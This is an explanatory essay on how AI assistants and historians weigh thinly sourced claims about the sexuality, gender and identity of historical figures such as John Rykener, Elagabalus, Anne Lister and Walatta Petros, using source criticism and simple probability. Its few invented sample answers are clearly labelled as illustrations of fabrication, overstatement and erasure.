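# How AI assistants should report thinly sourced claims about the sexuality, gender and identity of historical people

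## What is a thinly sourced claim about a historical person's identity?

People ask AI assistants (chatbots and agents built on language models) whether someone long dead was gay, transgender, Jewish or Black. Letters and diaries may survive for a modern novelist, but for most people of earlier centuries the only record is a court entry or a paragraph in a chronicle, if there is one. Bennett (2000), in *"Lesbian-Like" and the Social History of Lesbianisms*, found only about a dozen women in the Middle Ages whom surviving sources explicitly connect with same-sex genital contact. All of them appear in fifteenth-century records, and the authorities imprisoned or executed every one.

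Claims about a historical person's sexuality, gender or identity are usually thinly sourced, meaning they rest on very few independent sources, however often people have repeated them. Sources are independent if they did not take their information from one another or from a common origin.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether John Rykener was gay. Nearly everything that anyone knows about Rykener comes from one document, the record of an interrogation before the mayor and aldermen of London in the 1390s. City officials had caught Rykener, in women's clothes and using the name Eleanor, with a man called John Britby beside a stall in Soper's Lane. Rykener confessed to sex with priests, friars and Oxford scholars, often for money, and to sex with women too. Here are three bad answers, made up for illustration:

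- Yes. In a letter of 1396, now in Oxford, Rykener wrote of his love for a Franciscan named Michael.
- Rykener was a transgender woman.
- There is no evidence about Rykener's sexual life. The city records mention only a charge of immorality.

No such letter exists, so the answer that cites it contains a fabrication, meaning an invented fact, quotation or source. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots produce catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents that were never in its archive. The notice also says that these tools cannot indicate that no information exists, which is too strong. Assistants can decline to answer because they do not know, which researchers call abstention, but they don't do it reliably. Chatbots generate about 15% of the reference questions the Library of Virginia receives by email, according to an estimate by Sarah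 Falls, who works there, in Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. The article also reports that people often do not believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist.

An answer that simply calls Rykener a transgender woman is an overstatement because it presents a disputed claim as if historians had established it. Serious scholars have proposed that reading, but with qualifications that the answer omits. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, lists this kind of overstatement as a possible risk for history but gives no measured rate.

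The denial is an erasure. Erasure means omitting, denying or softening an identity or relationship that the evidence supports or leaves open, and here the evidence is a detailed confession. The closest research on models is about gender in general. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that larger models tie gender to biological sex more strongly, and connected this with the erasure of transgender people. Nobody seems to have built a benchmark for claims about historical people, so evidence about how models handle such claims has to come from related tests like this one.

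### From the event to the reader

The answer that denies any evidence is more reasonable than it looks, because for about sixty years a careful reader of the standard printed guide would have come away with much the same impression. Following the source chain helps explain why. A source chain is the series of steps by which information travels from an event to a reader: witness, manuscript, copy, edition, translation, scholarly work, popular account. The Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *The Questioning of Eleanor Rykener (also known as John), A Cross-Dressing Prostitute* includes several of these steps on a single page.

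Both witnesses were prisoners. Britby told the mayor that he had taken Rykener for a woman, and a man under arrest had good reason to say so. Rykener answered the questions the court chose to ask. A clerk then translated the spoken English into Latin, and wrote of a "detestable unmentionable and ignominious vice" instead of naming the act. One historian, Jeremy Goldberg, has raised the possibility that the clerks invented the whole case as a political allegory about Richard II. No church court records survive from the period, so nobody can tell whether the church prosecuted Rykener for sodomy.

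Copying did no harm here, because the original roll survives, but it matters a good deal for Richard I of England. Harvey (2014) explains in an essay on medieval bed-sharing that the main evidence for Richard's homosexuality is a passage by the chronicler Roger of Howden about Richard and Philip II of France eating from the same dish and sleeping in the same bed. Versions of the story appear in two chronicles. Scholars once attributed one to Benedict, abbot of Peterborough, but now attribute both to Howden, so anyone relying on the old attribution mistakes one witness for two.

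The printed edition of the London rolls left out the details of Rykener's case. A. H. Thomas published it between 1924 and 1932 as a calendar, or summary, with ample detail on most cases. For this one he wrote a single line about two men "charged with immorality", one of whom had implicated people in religious orders. David Boyd and Ruth Mazo Karras brought the full text to light in 1995. The Internet Medieval Sourcebook accuses Thomas of suppressing it, which is a judgement about his motives.

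Translation also introduces smaller slips, some of which bear on the question. Rykener's clients at Oxford were *scolares ignotos*, which the translators render as "unsuspecting" scholars. That implies the scholars thought they were with a woman, but the Latin word more often means "unknown", which would not indicate what they thought. The woman who first dressed Rykener in women's clothes is Elizabeth Brouderer in the Latin. Her surname means "embroiderer", the trade Rykener later followed at Oxford, but the online translation has "Bronderer", which obscures the connection. The page's headings also give the date as 1395, although the hearing took place in December of Richard II's eighteenth year, which is December 1394.

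Scholars have changed the terms they use for Rykener, though the evidence has stayed the same. Boyd and Karras called Rykener a "transvestite" in the 1990s. In *John/Eleanor Rykener Revisited*, Karras and Linkinen (2016) report that Karras would now suggest thinking of Rykener as a transgender person. Together they use a more guarded term, calling Rykener's life "transgender-like", on the model of Bennett's "lesbian-like". They grant that Rykener's feelings are very hard to know from a brief court record.

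That caution is easily lost in popular accounts. The Lone Medievalist, a website, treats the use of "John" and "he" for Rykener as a mistake that scholars have lately begun to correct. It translates a phrase from the roll as "she named herself as 'Eleanor'"; in the Sourcebook the same phrase reads "calling [himself] Eleanor". The Latin pronoun, *se*, has no gender. Each translator had to supply one, though only the Sourcebook's brackets let the reader see it. (The participle next to it is masculine, as one would expect from a clerk who had just written "Johannes".)

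### Repeated, rare and disputed

A claim can also be repeated in many popular accounts and still be thinly sourced, because repetition adds no evidence. In November 2023 the North Hertfordshire Museum in England decided to refer to the Roman emperor Elagabalus as "she". Harris (2023), in *UK museum reclassifies Roman emperor as transgender*, repeated a Telegraph report and cited "research that reveals" the emperor was transgender. According to The Conversation's *Museum classifies Roman emperor as trans*, the museum relied on one quotation, "Call me not Lord, for I am a Lady". It comes from Cassius Dio, a senator who wrote his history under the patronage of the cousin who took the throne after Elagabalus's murder. Dio had a motive to discredit the dead emperor, and Roman authors routinely used sexual slurs. Julius Caesar's enemies, for example, called him the Queen of Bithynia.

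They might well make a language model more likely to state the claim, because models tend to reproduce errors that their training text repeats. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of crediting Thomas Edison alone with inventing the light bulb.

A thinly sourced claim is different from a long-tail fact, which is one that appears rarely in the text a model was trained on. John Fressh was the mayor who questioned Rykener. This is presumably a long-tail fact, but the court's own roll records it, and no historian has reason to doubt it. Elagabalus's gender, by contrast, is a famous subject, but the historical record on it is thin.

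A contested identity is one that competent scholars disagree about, and they can disagree even when the evidence is abundant, so a contested claim is not necessarily thinly sourced. Anne Lister, a Yorkshire landowner who died in 1840, left diaries, partly in code, that describe her love affairs with women in detail. Gonda's *Labels, Plaques and Identity Categories* recounts how York Civic Trust put up a plaque to her in 2018 with the words "gender-nonconforming entrepreneur". A petition accusing the organisers of erasing lesbian history drew about two thousand signatures in its first week, and the Trust replaced the plaque with one reading "Lesbian and Diarist".

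These problems need different remedies. A web search can make up for rarity, but only a new archival find, like Boyd and Karras's, can add to a thin record. No new document would have settled the quarrel in York, where the diaries were already in print.

### Four claims in one question

The question "Was Rykener gay?" combines at least four questions: what Rykener did, what Rykener felt, what relationship Rykener had with someone else, and which modern label fits.

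| | Act | Feeling | Relationship | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rykener | Confessed to sex with many men and women | Almost nothing, beyond preferring priests because they paid more | No lasting partner on record | "Transvestite" in the 1990s, "transgender-like" in 2016 |
| Richard I | Shared a table and a bed with Philip II | Philip loved him "as his own soul", in the chronicler's words | An alliance, or a love affair, depending on the historian | Gay icon to some modern readers; historians disagree |
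| Anne Lister | Recorded sex with several women | "I love, & only love, the fairer sex" | Took communion with Ann Walker to seal their union | Lesbian, gender-nonconforming, or closer to a man |

Most bad reasoning about these people treats evidence for one kind of claim as proof of another. One example is the argument that Richard shared a bed with Philip, so they were lovers, so Richard was gay. Harvey rejects the first step. Among high-status medieval men, sharing a bed was a public token of peace or favour, and medieval artists painted the three Magi asleep in one bed with their crowns on. On this reading, Richard's father was alarmed because his son had allied himself with the family's worst enemy.

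That explains the shared bed, but it does less to explain the "vehement love" that Howden also mentions, or a hermit's warning to Richard in 1195 to remember the destruction of Sodom. Historians who argue for a queer Richard rely on both passages. Since both come from Howden, the case has more parts than the popular version suggests but not many more sources.

Lister's row shows how little the label can depend on the other three. Nobody in the argument over whether to call her a lesbian doubts whom she slept with. The theorist Jack Halberstam argues that "lesbian" is a mistake because she thought of herself as "something closer to manhood". Gonda reads the diaries as those of a woman looking for others like herself. Lister herself told a friend that "Saffic" regard had artifice in it and was very different from her own.

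People at this level disagree about what a label is for. The Conversation's article on Elagabalus argues that nobody can apply modern Western identities to people who did not have them. Mowat (2019), an ancient historian, replies in effect that all writing about the past is translation, that translation is always interpretation, and that using present-day terms is a legitimate choice. The two could agree on every fact about a given Roman and still disagree about the label, so an assistant that only gives a label, or only refuses to use one, leaves out what the evidence can settle. Refusing also has another drawback. Dominique Bouchard of English Heritage suggested to Gonda that historians who insist on nuance before a general audience may end up saying nothing, or hiding the queerness of the people they describe.

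Disputes over religion and ethnicity have the same structure. In the late fifteenth century the Spanish Inquisition tried Christians of Jewish descent for keeping Jewish customs in secret. Refusing pork is an act, private belief belongs with feeling, and ties to a family or congregation are relationships. Whether one of these Christians "was Jewish" depends on whether the word means descent, practice or conviction. As with Rykener, much of the evidence comes from confessions to hostile officials.

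### Confidence, memory and search

An assistant also has to convey how sure it is, either with a number or with a hedge, which is wording that lowers the stated confidence in a claim, such as "probably" or "according to one chronicle". Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant makes twenty statements about medieval records, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If nine of the first ten and six of the second ten are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. If only six of the 90% statements are correct, it is badly overconfident at that level.

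Calibration alone is not enough, though. If the assistant had given all twenty statements 75% confidence, it would still be perfectly calibrated, since fifteen of them are right, but the user would not know which to trust. Measuring calibration also requires knowing which statements are true. Anyone can read the roll and confirm that it mentions a Carmelite friar, but there is no established answer to whether Rykener was a trans woman, so calibration applies most clearly to statements about the evidence.

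How much to trust an answer also depends on whether the assistant worked from memory or from search. When a model answers from memory, it produces text from patterns it absorbed in training, without consulting a document. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested models on material from the Chinese imperial examinations. The best averaged about 34 points, against 29.33 for a historian working without books. The models often gave a correct general definition but omitted or invented specifics, such as the name of a punishment or the date when an official title changed. Such errors matter for thinly sourced claims because a few specifics are the only evidence for them.

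When an assistant answers from search, it retrieves documents and writes from them. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, describe archives that now offer this. A user asks what happened on 1 January 1944 and gets a short text with references to the records behind it. Being able to open the references helps the user, but the answer can be no better than the documents the search returns. An assistant that retrieved only Thomas's one-line summary would tell the user about a charge of immorality and nothing else.

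## How do historians weigh a thin record?

Historians use source criticism to decide how far to believe a document. They ask who wrote it and when, what the writer wanted, how the writer got the information, and whether anyone else reported the same thing without relying on this writer.

One example is Elagabalus, the Roman emperor whom a British museum began calling "she" in 2023. Cassius Dio, the main witness, was the emperor's contemporary, and The Conversation counts him as part of the regime. That makes him a better source than historians of the ancient world usually have, since few of their written sources are contemporary.

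But Dio's patron was the next emperor, so Dio had a reason to discredit Elagabalus. GCN's *UK museum reclassifies Roman Emperor as transgender woman* (2023) reports that Andrew Wallace-Hadrill, a Cambridge classicist, suggested Dio was doing this. The charge would have damaged Elagabalus's reputation. North Lincolnshire Museum's *Elagabalus* explains that Romans were used to same-sex relationships but scorned a man who took the feminine role.

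In Dio's account, the emperor said "Call me not Lord, for I am a Lady" to an athlete named Zoticus when they first met. We don't know how the words reached Dio from the palace, and ancient historians felt free to compose dialogue.

Two other ancient accounts, one by Herodian and one in the anonymous *Historia Augusta*, dwell on the emperor's dress or sexual habits. Both are hostile. The *Historia Augusta* was written more than a century later and borrows from Herodian, so the three texts are not three independent sources.

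The same thing happened again in 2023, much faster. Mouriquand (2023), in *UK museum says Roman emperor Elagabalus was transgender*, attributed Elagabalus's request to be called "lady" to "research". The Washington Times (2023), citing the BBC, attributed it to "classical texts". Both attributions trace back to the museum's one quotation from Dio. By then the claim had also become more certain. Keith Hoskins, the local councillor responsible for the museum, said, "We know that Elagabalus identified as a woman". The record supports the weaker claim that a hostile contemporary reported Elagabalus asking to be called "lady".

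None of this proves Dio wrong, so the question remains open. Enemies repeat embarrassing truths as well as inventing lies, and a request for a particular form of address is more specific than the stock Roman insult.

### Putting numbers on a witness

Simple arithmetic on an invented example, with invented figures, shows how much each of these doubts matters. Suppose a medieval chronicle reports that a duke had a male lover.

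Suppose that before reading the chronicle, a historian thinks there is a 10% chance that the duke had a male lover. This starting estimate is called the prior. Among 1,000 dukes about whom the historian knows equally little, 100 would then have had a male lover and 900 would not. Suppose a passage like this would turn up for 30% of the dukes who had a male lover and, because chroniclers lie and misunderstand, for 10% of those who did not. That makes 30 true reports and 90 false ones. Since 30 of the 120 reports are true, the passage raises the historian's estimate from 10% to 25%.

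What moved the figure from 10% to 25% was the ratio between 30% and 10%. The passage is three times likelier to exist if the claim is true. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it gives a shortcut:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is 25% again.

Suppose a reader never sees the chronicle but finds the story in three modern biographies. The reader treats each one as a separate witness and multiplies the odds by 3 each time. The odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, and the claim now looks 75% likely. If the reader then looked up the chronicle and mistakenly counted it as a fourth witness, the claim would look 90% likely.

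Both figures are wrong, because the biographers all got the story from the chronicle. Once the chronicle exists, they would repeat it whether or not the duke had a lover. Each biography therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct answer is still 25%. A biographer who had also found, say, household accounts would add evidence, but only as much as the accounts provided.

Hostility weakens a source's evidence by making false reports more common. Suppose the chronicler hated the duke's family, and such a writer would accuse 30% of the dukes for whom the charge was true and 24% of those for whom it was false. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the chance that the claim is true rises only from 10% to about 12%. Someone who thinks Roman writers made this charge against any emperor they disliked would give Dio a ratio about this low, while someone who finds his details too odd to be stock abuse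 would choose a higher one. The underlying disagreement about Elagabalus's behaviour is over that number, which nobody can measure.

### The prior, including the usual one

The prior deserves as much scrutiny as the witness, because it varies greatly with time and place. Halperin (2000) reports in *How to Do the History of Male Homosexuality* that between 1432 and 1502 the authorities in Florence, a city of about 40,000, formally incriminated as many as 17,000 people for sodomy. Two of every three men who reached the age of forty in that period faced such a charge at least once. An accusation is not a conviction, but a 10% prior for sex between males would look too low there. If the invented duke had lived in a place where a 50% prior was reasonable, the same chronicle would this time have legitimately raised the probability of the claim to 75%.

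Those figures are about acts and provide little evidence about exclusive desire, since most of the older partners were below the age at which Florentine men customarily married, thirty to thirty-five.

People often accept a prior probability of zero without the argument they would demand for one of 50%. A biographer who assumes that a subject was heterosexual has set the chance of anything else at or near zero. If it is zero, no letter or confession can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The biographer then has to explain away each new piece of evidence as a convention of the period, a joke or a slander.

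Bennett finds this habit in women's history. Gerda Lerner pitied medieval nuns for having to give up sex with men and motherhood. In Jo Ann McNamara's long history of nuns, as Bennett reads it, only men seem to threaten the nuns' celibacy. Bennett includes her own early work, which sorted peasant women into daughters, wives and widows. She warns that scholars can explain away almost any reference to same-sex love, and asks readers to be suspicious of each such denial.

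Most people in most societies married, and many had children, so it is reasonable to start with a high prior that a given person desired the other sex. But a marriage is evidence of that desire only if people without it were less likely to marry. In *Revolutions, Universals, and Sexual Categories* (1989), Boswell points out that Athenians did not expect marriage to follow from romantic attachment, so we can infer almost nothing about whom an Athenian man desired from the fact that he had a wife. Mariana Belcombe, whom Anne Lister described as the love of her life, married Charles Lawton in 1816 largely because she had no other means of support. A historian with only the parish register would have seen nothing unusual about her marriage.

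"Heterosexual" is also a modern label, so anyone who refuses to call a medieval woman a lesbian because the category did not exist should refuse to call her straight too. Bennett suggests that if medieval Europeans had sexual identities, the clearest may have been those of the celibate and the virgin.

### What silence is worth

Often there is no chronicle, and someone argues that the silence itself shows there was nothing to record. The same arithmetic can test that argument. Suppose that a relationship between two women would leave no trace 95% of the time if it was real, and that there would be no trace 99% of the time if it was not, the other 1% being false rumours. Out of 1,000 pairs of women with a prior of 10%, there would be no trace for 95 of the 100 pairs with a real relationship and 891 of the 900 others. The chance of a real relationship, given silence, is therefore 95 out of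 986, or about 9.6%, which is less than half a percentage point below the prior.

Records tie only a dozen or so medieval women to sex with other women. Seven of them died in a single set of executions at Bruges in 1482–83, and the rest come from Speyer, Rottweil and a French royal register. Sex between women surely happened elsewhere too, but we know of these cases because officials prosecuted them and the paperwork survived. Most penitentials, the handbooks priests used to assign penance, either left out sex between women or ranked it as a lesser sin than sex between men. Women also wrote less than men, and less of what they wrote has survived.

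Anne Lister's case shows how easily a diary can leave out the sexual side of a relationship. Her partner, Ann Walker, also kept a diary, and part of it, from 1834 to 1835, has been found. It covers some of the same days as Lister's, but Walker never discussed sex as Lister did. If Walker's diary had been the only one to survive, a cautious historian might have described the two women as close friends.

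Another gap in the history books, which lasted about a century, was deliberate. John Lister, who inherited the family house, worked out the code of Anne Lister's diaries with a friend near the end of the nineteenth century. When he saw what the diaries contained, he hid them behind wooden panels. Later historians used the diaries without mentioning the coded parts. Helena Whitbread, who published the first coded extracts in 1988, describes her work in *Caroline Gonda in Conversation with Helena Whitbread* (2023). The archive had a key to the code, but Anne had left no punctuation or spaces between words, so Whitbread had to convert the symbols to letters and then decide where each word began. She started with the pages for 1817 and thought at first that Anne was mourning the loss of her best friend to a marriage. She would have discovered her mistake sooner if she had read the 1816 volume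 first, but it was at the very end of the series.

The decoded diary settled whom Lister slept with, again because of the likelihood ratio. Rumours went round in 1988 that the text was a hoax. If it is genuine, it is a private account that Lister wrote in cipher soon after the events, and not to please or harm an enemy. Hardly anyone would write years of such entries about affairs that never happened. If real affairs make such entries 10,000 times more likely, a prior of 10% becomes 99.9%, and arguing over the prior is a waste of time. The diary is weaker evidence of Lister's feelings, because Whitbread thinks Lister wrote with a strong sense of drama, almost as an onlooker at her own life.

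Silence in the sources is usually weak evidence that something did not exist, but it does count when somebody would probably have written the thing down. Boswell therefore goes too far when he says that lack of attention in the sources "can in no wise" count as such evidence.

Edward Hyde, Lord Cornbury, governed New York and New Jersey from 1701 to 1708 and is popularly remembered for wearing women's clothes in public. OutHistory's *Edward Hyde, Lord Cornbury (1661-1723)* summarises the historian Patricia Bonomi's finding that the evidence consists of four letters in which three colonists, all members of a faction opposed to him, discussed a rumour. The New York Sun's *The Queen's Own* names them as Morris, Robert Livingston and Elias Neau. The two accounts date the letters slightly differently, to 1707–1709 and 1706–1708. One letter quoted in NYC LGBT Historic Sites Project's *Portrait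 of an Unidentified Woman* describes Cornbury showing himself on the ramparts of the fort, where he "draws a World of Spectators about him".

If Lord Cornbury had worn women's clothes in public while governor of New York, other people would probably have recorded it. Rosen (2016), in *Sex-Pol Cornbury*, quotes Bonomi's argument that the sight "would have scandalized friend and foe alike", and New York had arrested two men in the previous century for appearing in public in women's clothes. Yet Bonomi found no mention of it apart from four letters by three of Cornbury's political enemies. Suppose that a governor who did this had a 20% chance of escaping all other mention, and one who did not had a 99% chance. From a prior of 10%, the silence alone lowers the probability of the claim to about 2%, and the enemies' letters raise it only slightly.

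That applies to what Cornbury wore on the ramparts, but silence is very weak evidence about what he wore in his own rooms. One of the letters says he dressed in women's clothes almost every day, without saying where.

Many people know the story from a portrait in the New-York Historical Society of a heavy-jawed figure in a blue dress. The first recorded link between the portrait and Cornbury dates from 1796, 73 years after his death, and rests on a letter and some country-house gossip. The portrait is now titled "Portrait of an Unidentified Woman". Google Arts & Culture suggests that it may have been painted to slander him, and if so it has the same origin as the letters. In either case, the portrait is weak corroboration for the story.

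### Altered poems and decayed DNA

When evidence has been edited before it reaches historians, they have to judge the editing too. Michelangelo wrote love poems to a young Roman nobleman, Tommaso Cavalieri. His grand-nephew published the poems in 1623 and changed the gender of the pronouns, according to The Public Domain Review's *The Sonnets of Michelangelo (1904 edition)*. The University of Iowa's notes on the sonnets mention the grand-nephew's distress at expressions of Platonic love between men. He also changed other wording. In *Michael Angelo's Sonnets*, the Victorian critic John Addington Symonds compared Michelangelo's version of one sonnet with the grand-nephew's and found that they agreed in only one line.

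For 240 years, anyone who read the printed poems, however carefully, was reading the grand-nephew's version. Even a hundred scholars quoting the 1623 text would have added no new evidence. Cesare Guasti corrected this by going back to Michelangelo's own manuscripts for his 1863 edition, which Symonds translated into English. The dispute over Walatta Petros, a seventeenth-century Ethiopian saint, also centres on the work of editors and translators.

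Scholars disagreed about the meaning of the restored text. Guasti doubted that the sonnets meant what they appeared to mean. Another Italian scholar, Gotti, proposed that letters Michelangelo had addressed to Cavalieri were really for the poet Vittoria Colonna. Symonds thought these theories hardly more honourable than the old garbling of the text. He had independent support, because Michelangelo's contemporary Benedetto Varchi had stated that two of the sonnets were for Cavalieri, and one of them ends with a pun on Cavalieri's name. Even so, Symonds described them only as an artist's homage to the worth and beauty of an excellent young man. The manuscripts establish that Michelangelo addressed passionate verse to a man, but not what the two of them did or how Michelangelo would have described himself.

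In 1968, workers laying a water pipe at Suontaka in Finland found a bronze-hilted sword, and an archaeologist then uncovered a grave from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. The evidence had decayed, but the skeleton had the oval brooches of a woman's costume and a second sword, without a hilt, at the hip. For years the National Museum of Finland displayed the burial as evidence of female leaders. Sceptics said the grave must have held two bodies.

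In *A Woman with a Sword?* (2021), Moilanen, Kirkinen and colleagues first reread the excavator's notes. The pit was the right size for one body, and the excavator had looked for a second but found none. The famous bronze-hilted sword had probably lain higher up, in the soil that filled the grave, so someone may have put it there later. Only the plainer blade certainly belonged to the dead person.

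Next the team extracted DNA from a fragment of thigh bone and got 8,329 usable reads (short stretches of sequence), too few for the standard tests of sex. So they took data from people whose chromosomes were known, cut it down to the same number of reads, and compared four possible explanations for the DNA from the grave: a female (XX), a male (XY), a mixture caused by contamination, or a male with an extra X chromosome (XXY, or Klinefelter syndrome). The model's probabilities were 99.75% for XXY, 0.25% for contamination, and almost zero for the other two.

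The 99.75% figure is the chance that the person was XXY only if the priors behind it are right. XXY occurs in about 1 in 576 male births, so it was an unlikely explanation to begin with. Moilanen and colleagues say that XXY remains the most likely answer unless one assumes a considerably high prior chance of contamination. If the 99.75% comes from treating the four situations as equally likely at the outset, a rough calculation using the true rarity of XXY and a 10% prior chance of contamination gives odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of XXY. With a contamination prior of about 25%, the odds are even. When the team used only the 2,534 reads that showed the chemical damage typical of old DNA, the model's support for XXY was stronger, and the same calculation gives about 20 to 1. XXY is a likely explanation on this evidence, but less certain than 99.75% suggests. The signal from the Y chromosome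 was also at the low end of what one would expect from a person who had one.

Even if we were certain of the person's chromosomes, we would not know their gender. Some XXY men never notice they have the condition. Archaeologists have also found XXY in remains from Viking Age Iceland and Neolithic Germany, and nobody reported anything unusual about those graves. The clothes may not settle the question either, because the mourners chose them. Moilanen and colleagues wrote that the person's gender identity "may well have been non-binary", but added that the person could have identified anywhere on the gender spectrum.

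Public accounts of the study soon dropped its hedges. The University of Turku's *The Suontaka burial is an example of the flexibility of gender roles* (2021), a summary from the lead researcher's university, presents the person as an example of a social identity outside the gender binary, without the word "may". CTV News' *Medieval Finnish grave that puzzled researchers for decades* reported a 99.75% probability that the grave held one person, but the model did not calculate that probability. The evidence for a single body was the size of the pit and the notes of an excavator working at minus ten degrees.

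### The dispute over modern labels

After weighing the evidence, a historian still has to choose a word for the person. Historians of sexuality have argued for decades over whether homosexual people, as distinct from homosexual acts, are a recent invention. They usually cite the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued in 1976 that nineteenth-century medicine turned the sodomite, a person who had committed a forbidden act, into the homosexual, a kind of person. Bennett calls the rigid version of this view "pseudo-Foucaultian", so she apparently does not attribute all of it to Foucault.

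Halperin defends a careful version. He accepts that people had same-sex desires, and even names for them, before the word "homosexuality" first appeared in print in 1869. His claim is that no earlier category covered the same ground. What the modern word joins together, Europeans used to keep apart:

- **Effeminacy** was softness, and often meant too much interest in women. Shakespeare's Romeo complains that Juliet's beauty has made him "effeminate".
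- **Pederasty or "active" sodomy** was a man's penetration of someone younger or lower in rank. It could be a sin or a crime without making him unmanly.
- **Friendship** between equals allowed passionate language. Montaigne wrote of two souls so blended that the seam between them disappeared, and nobody was supposed to be shocked.
- **Inversion** meant a man's wish to take a woman's part, in dress and manner as well as in bed.

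This matters for reading evidence as well as for choosing labels. A modern reader who finds a knight called "effeminate" in a chronicle will probably take it as a hint that he was gay, when the writer may have meant that he spent too much time with ladies. The remark that Philip of France loved Richard I "as his own soul" closely resembles the language of friendship that Halperin describes. If chroniclers used such phrases as readily for allies as for lovers, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the remark barely changes the probability that the two men were lovers.

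Boswell wrote against an earlier and blunter form of the argument. He compares the two camps to medieval philosophers. Realists hold that categories describe differences that already exist, while nominalists think people create the categories by agreeing on names. He says a strict nominalist would have to believe there was no gravity before Newton, while a strict realist would point to the Roman word *gravitas*, which only means heaviness. Both are wrong, because things can exist before anyone has a good word for them.

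Boswell then cites evidence that people sorted one another by sexual preference. Plutarch argued that a noble lover doesn't care whether the beloved is male or female, which he probably wouldn't have done unless some people disagreed. In the ninth century Qusta ibn Luqa wrote that some men are disposed towards women, some towards men and some towards both, although he had no names for these groups. Alan of Lille made the same three-way division in the twelfth century.

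Halperin replies that a preference is not an orientation. He argues that the men in these texts often present their taste as a choice, "more like vegetarianism", and that it does not mark them as a separate kind of man. This explains Plutarch well, but it is less convincing for Qusta, who thought the disposition was often inherited, or for Thomas Aquinas, who thought some men were naturally inclined towards other men. Some of Boswell's other examples are weaker. He quotes the Greek novelist Longus as calling a character "homosexual by nature", but this translation assumes the point in dispute, because Longus's word is *paiderastes*, a lover of boys.

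The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to Bennett, Halperin had agreed by 1998 that sexual identities existed before the nineteenth century, and thought historians should find out how they differed from modern ones.

Bennett's own proposal is the term "lesbian-like", for women whose lives offered particular opportunities for same-sex love, who resisted the norms of marriage, or who lived where they could support other women. The word "lesbian" makes historians face a possibility they might prefer to avoid, and "like" marks the resemblance as partial. The term describes a woman's circumstances, so it can cover an unmarried woman who never desired another woman and should not be read as "probably lesbian". Martha Vicinus, another historian, objected that the term directs attention to what nobody can know.

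Kit Heyam makes a related argument about gender in *Before We Were Trans* (2022), calling for a trans history that includes people who lived outside the gender expected of them, without first requiring proof of a modern trans identity. For Heyam, people who did so partly for safety or work can still be part of that history, and more than one group can claim the same person. On this view, Lister can belong to both lesbian and trans history.

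The best argument for using a modern word is that historians do it all the time. Bennett points out that they call the banker Jakob Fugger a capitalist, although he lived long before Adam Smith, and call Aquinas Catholic, although the word changed its meaning after the Reformation. "Lesbian" is also less modern than these examples might suggest, since a Byzantine commentator linked it with sex between women in the tenth century and English writers did so by the 1730s. If historians demand a perfect match only for words about sexuality, they are applying a special rule that will predictably lead readers who find no label to assume that the person was straight.

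The best argument against applying a modern label to a historical person is that readers will infer other things from it, some of them false. If a historian calls a Florentine of 1470 gay because he had sex with a youth, readers will suppose that he belonged to a minority, that he had little interest in women, and that older and younger men had sex with each other for the same reasons. Court records contradict the first assumption, and the other two don't follow from what he did. Calling Jakob Fugger a capitalist misleads readers too, but few of them feel they know from their own lives what it was like to be him.

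Neither argument holds for everyone, because a modern label leads to more false inferences about some people than about others. Anne Lister wrote that she loved only women, courted them all her life and had no wish to marry a man. She never called herself a lesbian, but most of what a modern reader would infer from the word is true of her, so the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Diaries Of Anne Lister* can list it after "mountaineer" without misleading readers much. Most of the inferences would be false for the Florentine, and nobody can check them for Elagabalus.

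## What does the dispute over Walatta Petros show?

Scholars disagree about what the text on Walatta Petros says, whereas historians who argue over what to call Anne Lister agree about what her diaries say. Walatta Petros was an Ethiopian noblewoman, born in 1592, who married young and lost three children in infancy. She then left her husband, became a nun and led resistance to the Roman Catholicism that Portuguese Jesuits had brought to the royal court. By her death in 1642 she had founded seven religious communities, and the Ethiopian Orthodox Church honours her as a saint.

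The dispute is about one book, a biography of Walatta Petros. According to the American Historical Association, nuns of her order composed it orally in the thirty years after she died. In 1672 two of them commanded a novice named Galawdewos to write it down in Ge'ez, the classical language of the Ethiopian church. Wendy Belcher, a literary scholar at Princeton, and Michael Kleiner, a specialist in Ge'ez, published the first English translation in 2015.

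Woldeyes (2020), in *Colonial Rewriting of African History*, accused the translators of putting sex into a holy book. Kleiner (2022), in *Disputed Translations from The Life and Struggles of Our Mother Walatta Petros*, answered him word by word.

### One sentence and one letter

In the disputed passage a priest presses Walatta Petros to explain why so many members of her community have died. She replies that she was sitting in the house one evening, facing the gate, when she saw some young women doing something with one another. Her heart "caught fire", and she begged God to relieve her of her charges or take her life. The two sides translate what she saw differently:

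| Ge'ez | The 2015 translation | Woldeyes |
|---|---|---|
| *dänagǝl* | young nuns | virgins, meaning novices who have not taken their vows |
| *yǝtgaffǝʿa* | pressing against each other | pushing one another |
| *yǝtmarrǝʿa* | being lustful with each other | behaving "adulterously", as a metaphor for worldliness |
| *aḥatti mǝslä aḥatti* | each with a female companion | one with another |

Most of the quarrel is over the Ge'ez word *yǝtmarrǝʿa* (ይትማርዓ). Changing its last letter gives *yǝtmarrǝḥa* (ይትማርሓ), from a root that means "to lead" or "to guide". With that reading, the young women are leading each other around, as in a game.

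Both words appear in the manuscripts. In *Controversy over Sexuality in the Gadla Walatta Petros*, a web page that defends her own work, Belcher reports that the nine oldest manuscripts have the word for lust and that only two late ones have the word for leading. Kleiner also counts nine manuscripts with the word for lust, including the earliest. He counts three others that either have the word for leading, *yǝtmarrǝḥa*, or leave the verb out, so the two accounts are consistent if one of the three omits it. He does not say in the article that these three are late, so that detail depends on Belcher's page. Woldeyes cites a figure of ten manuscripts with the word for lust, from Belcher's 2016 article *Same-Sex intimacies in the early African text Gädlä Wälättä P̣eṭros (1672)*.

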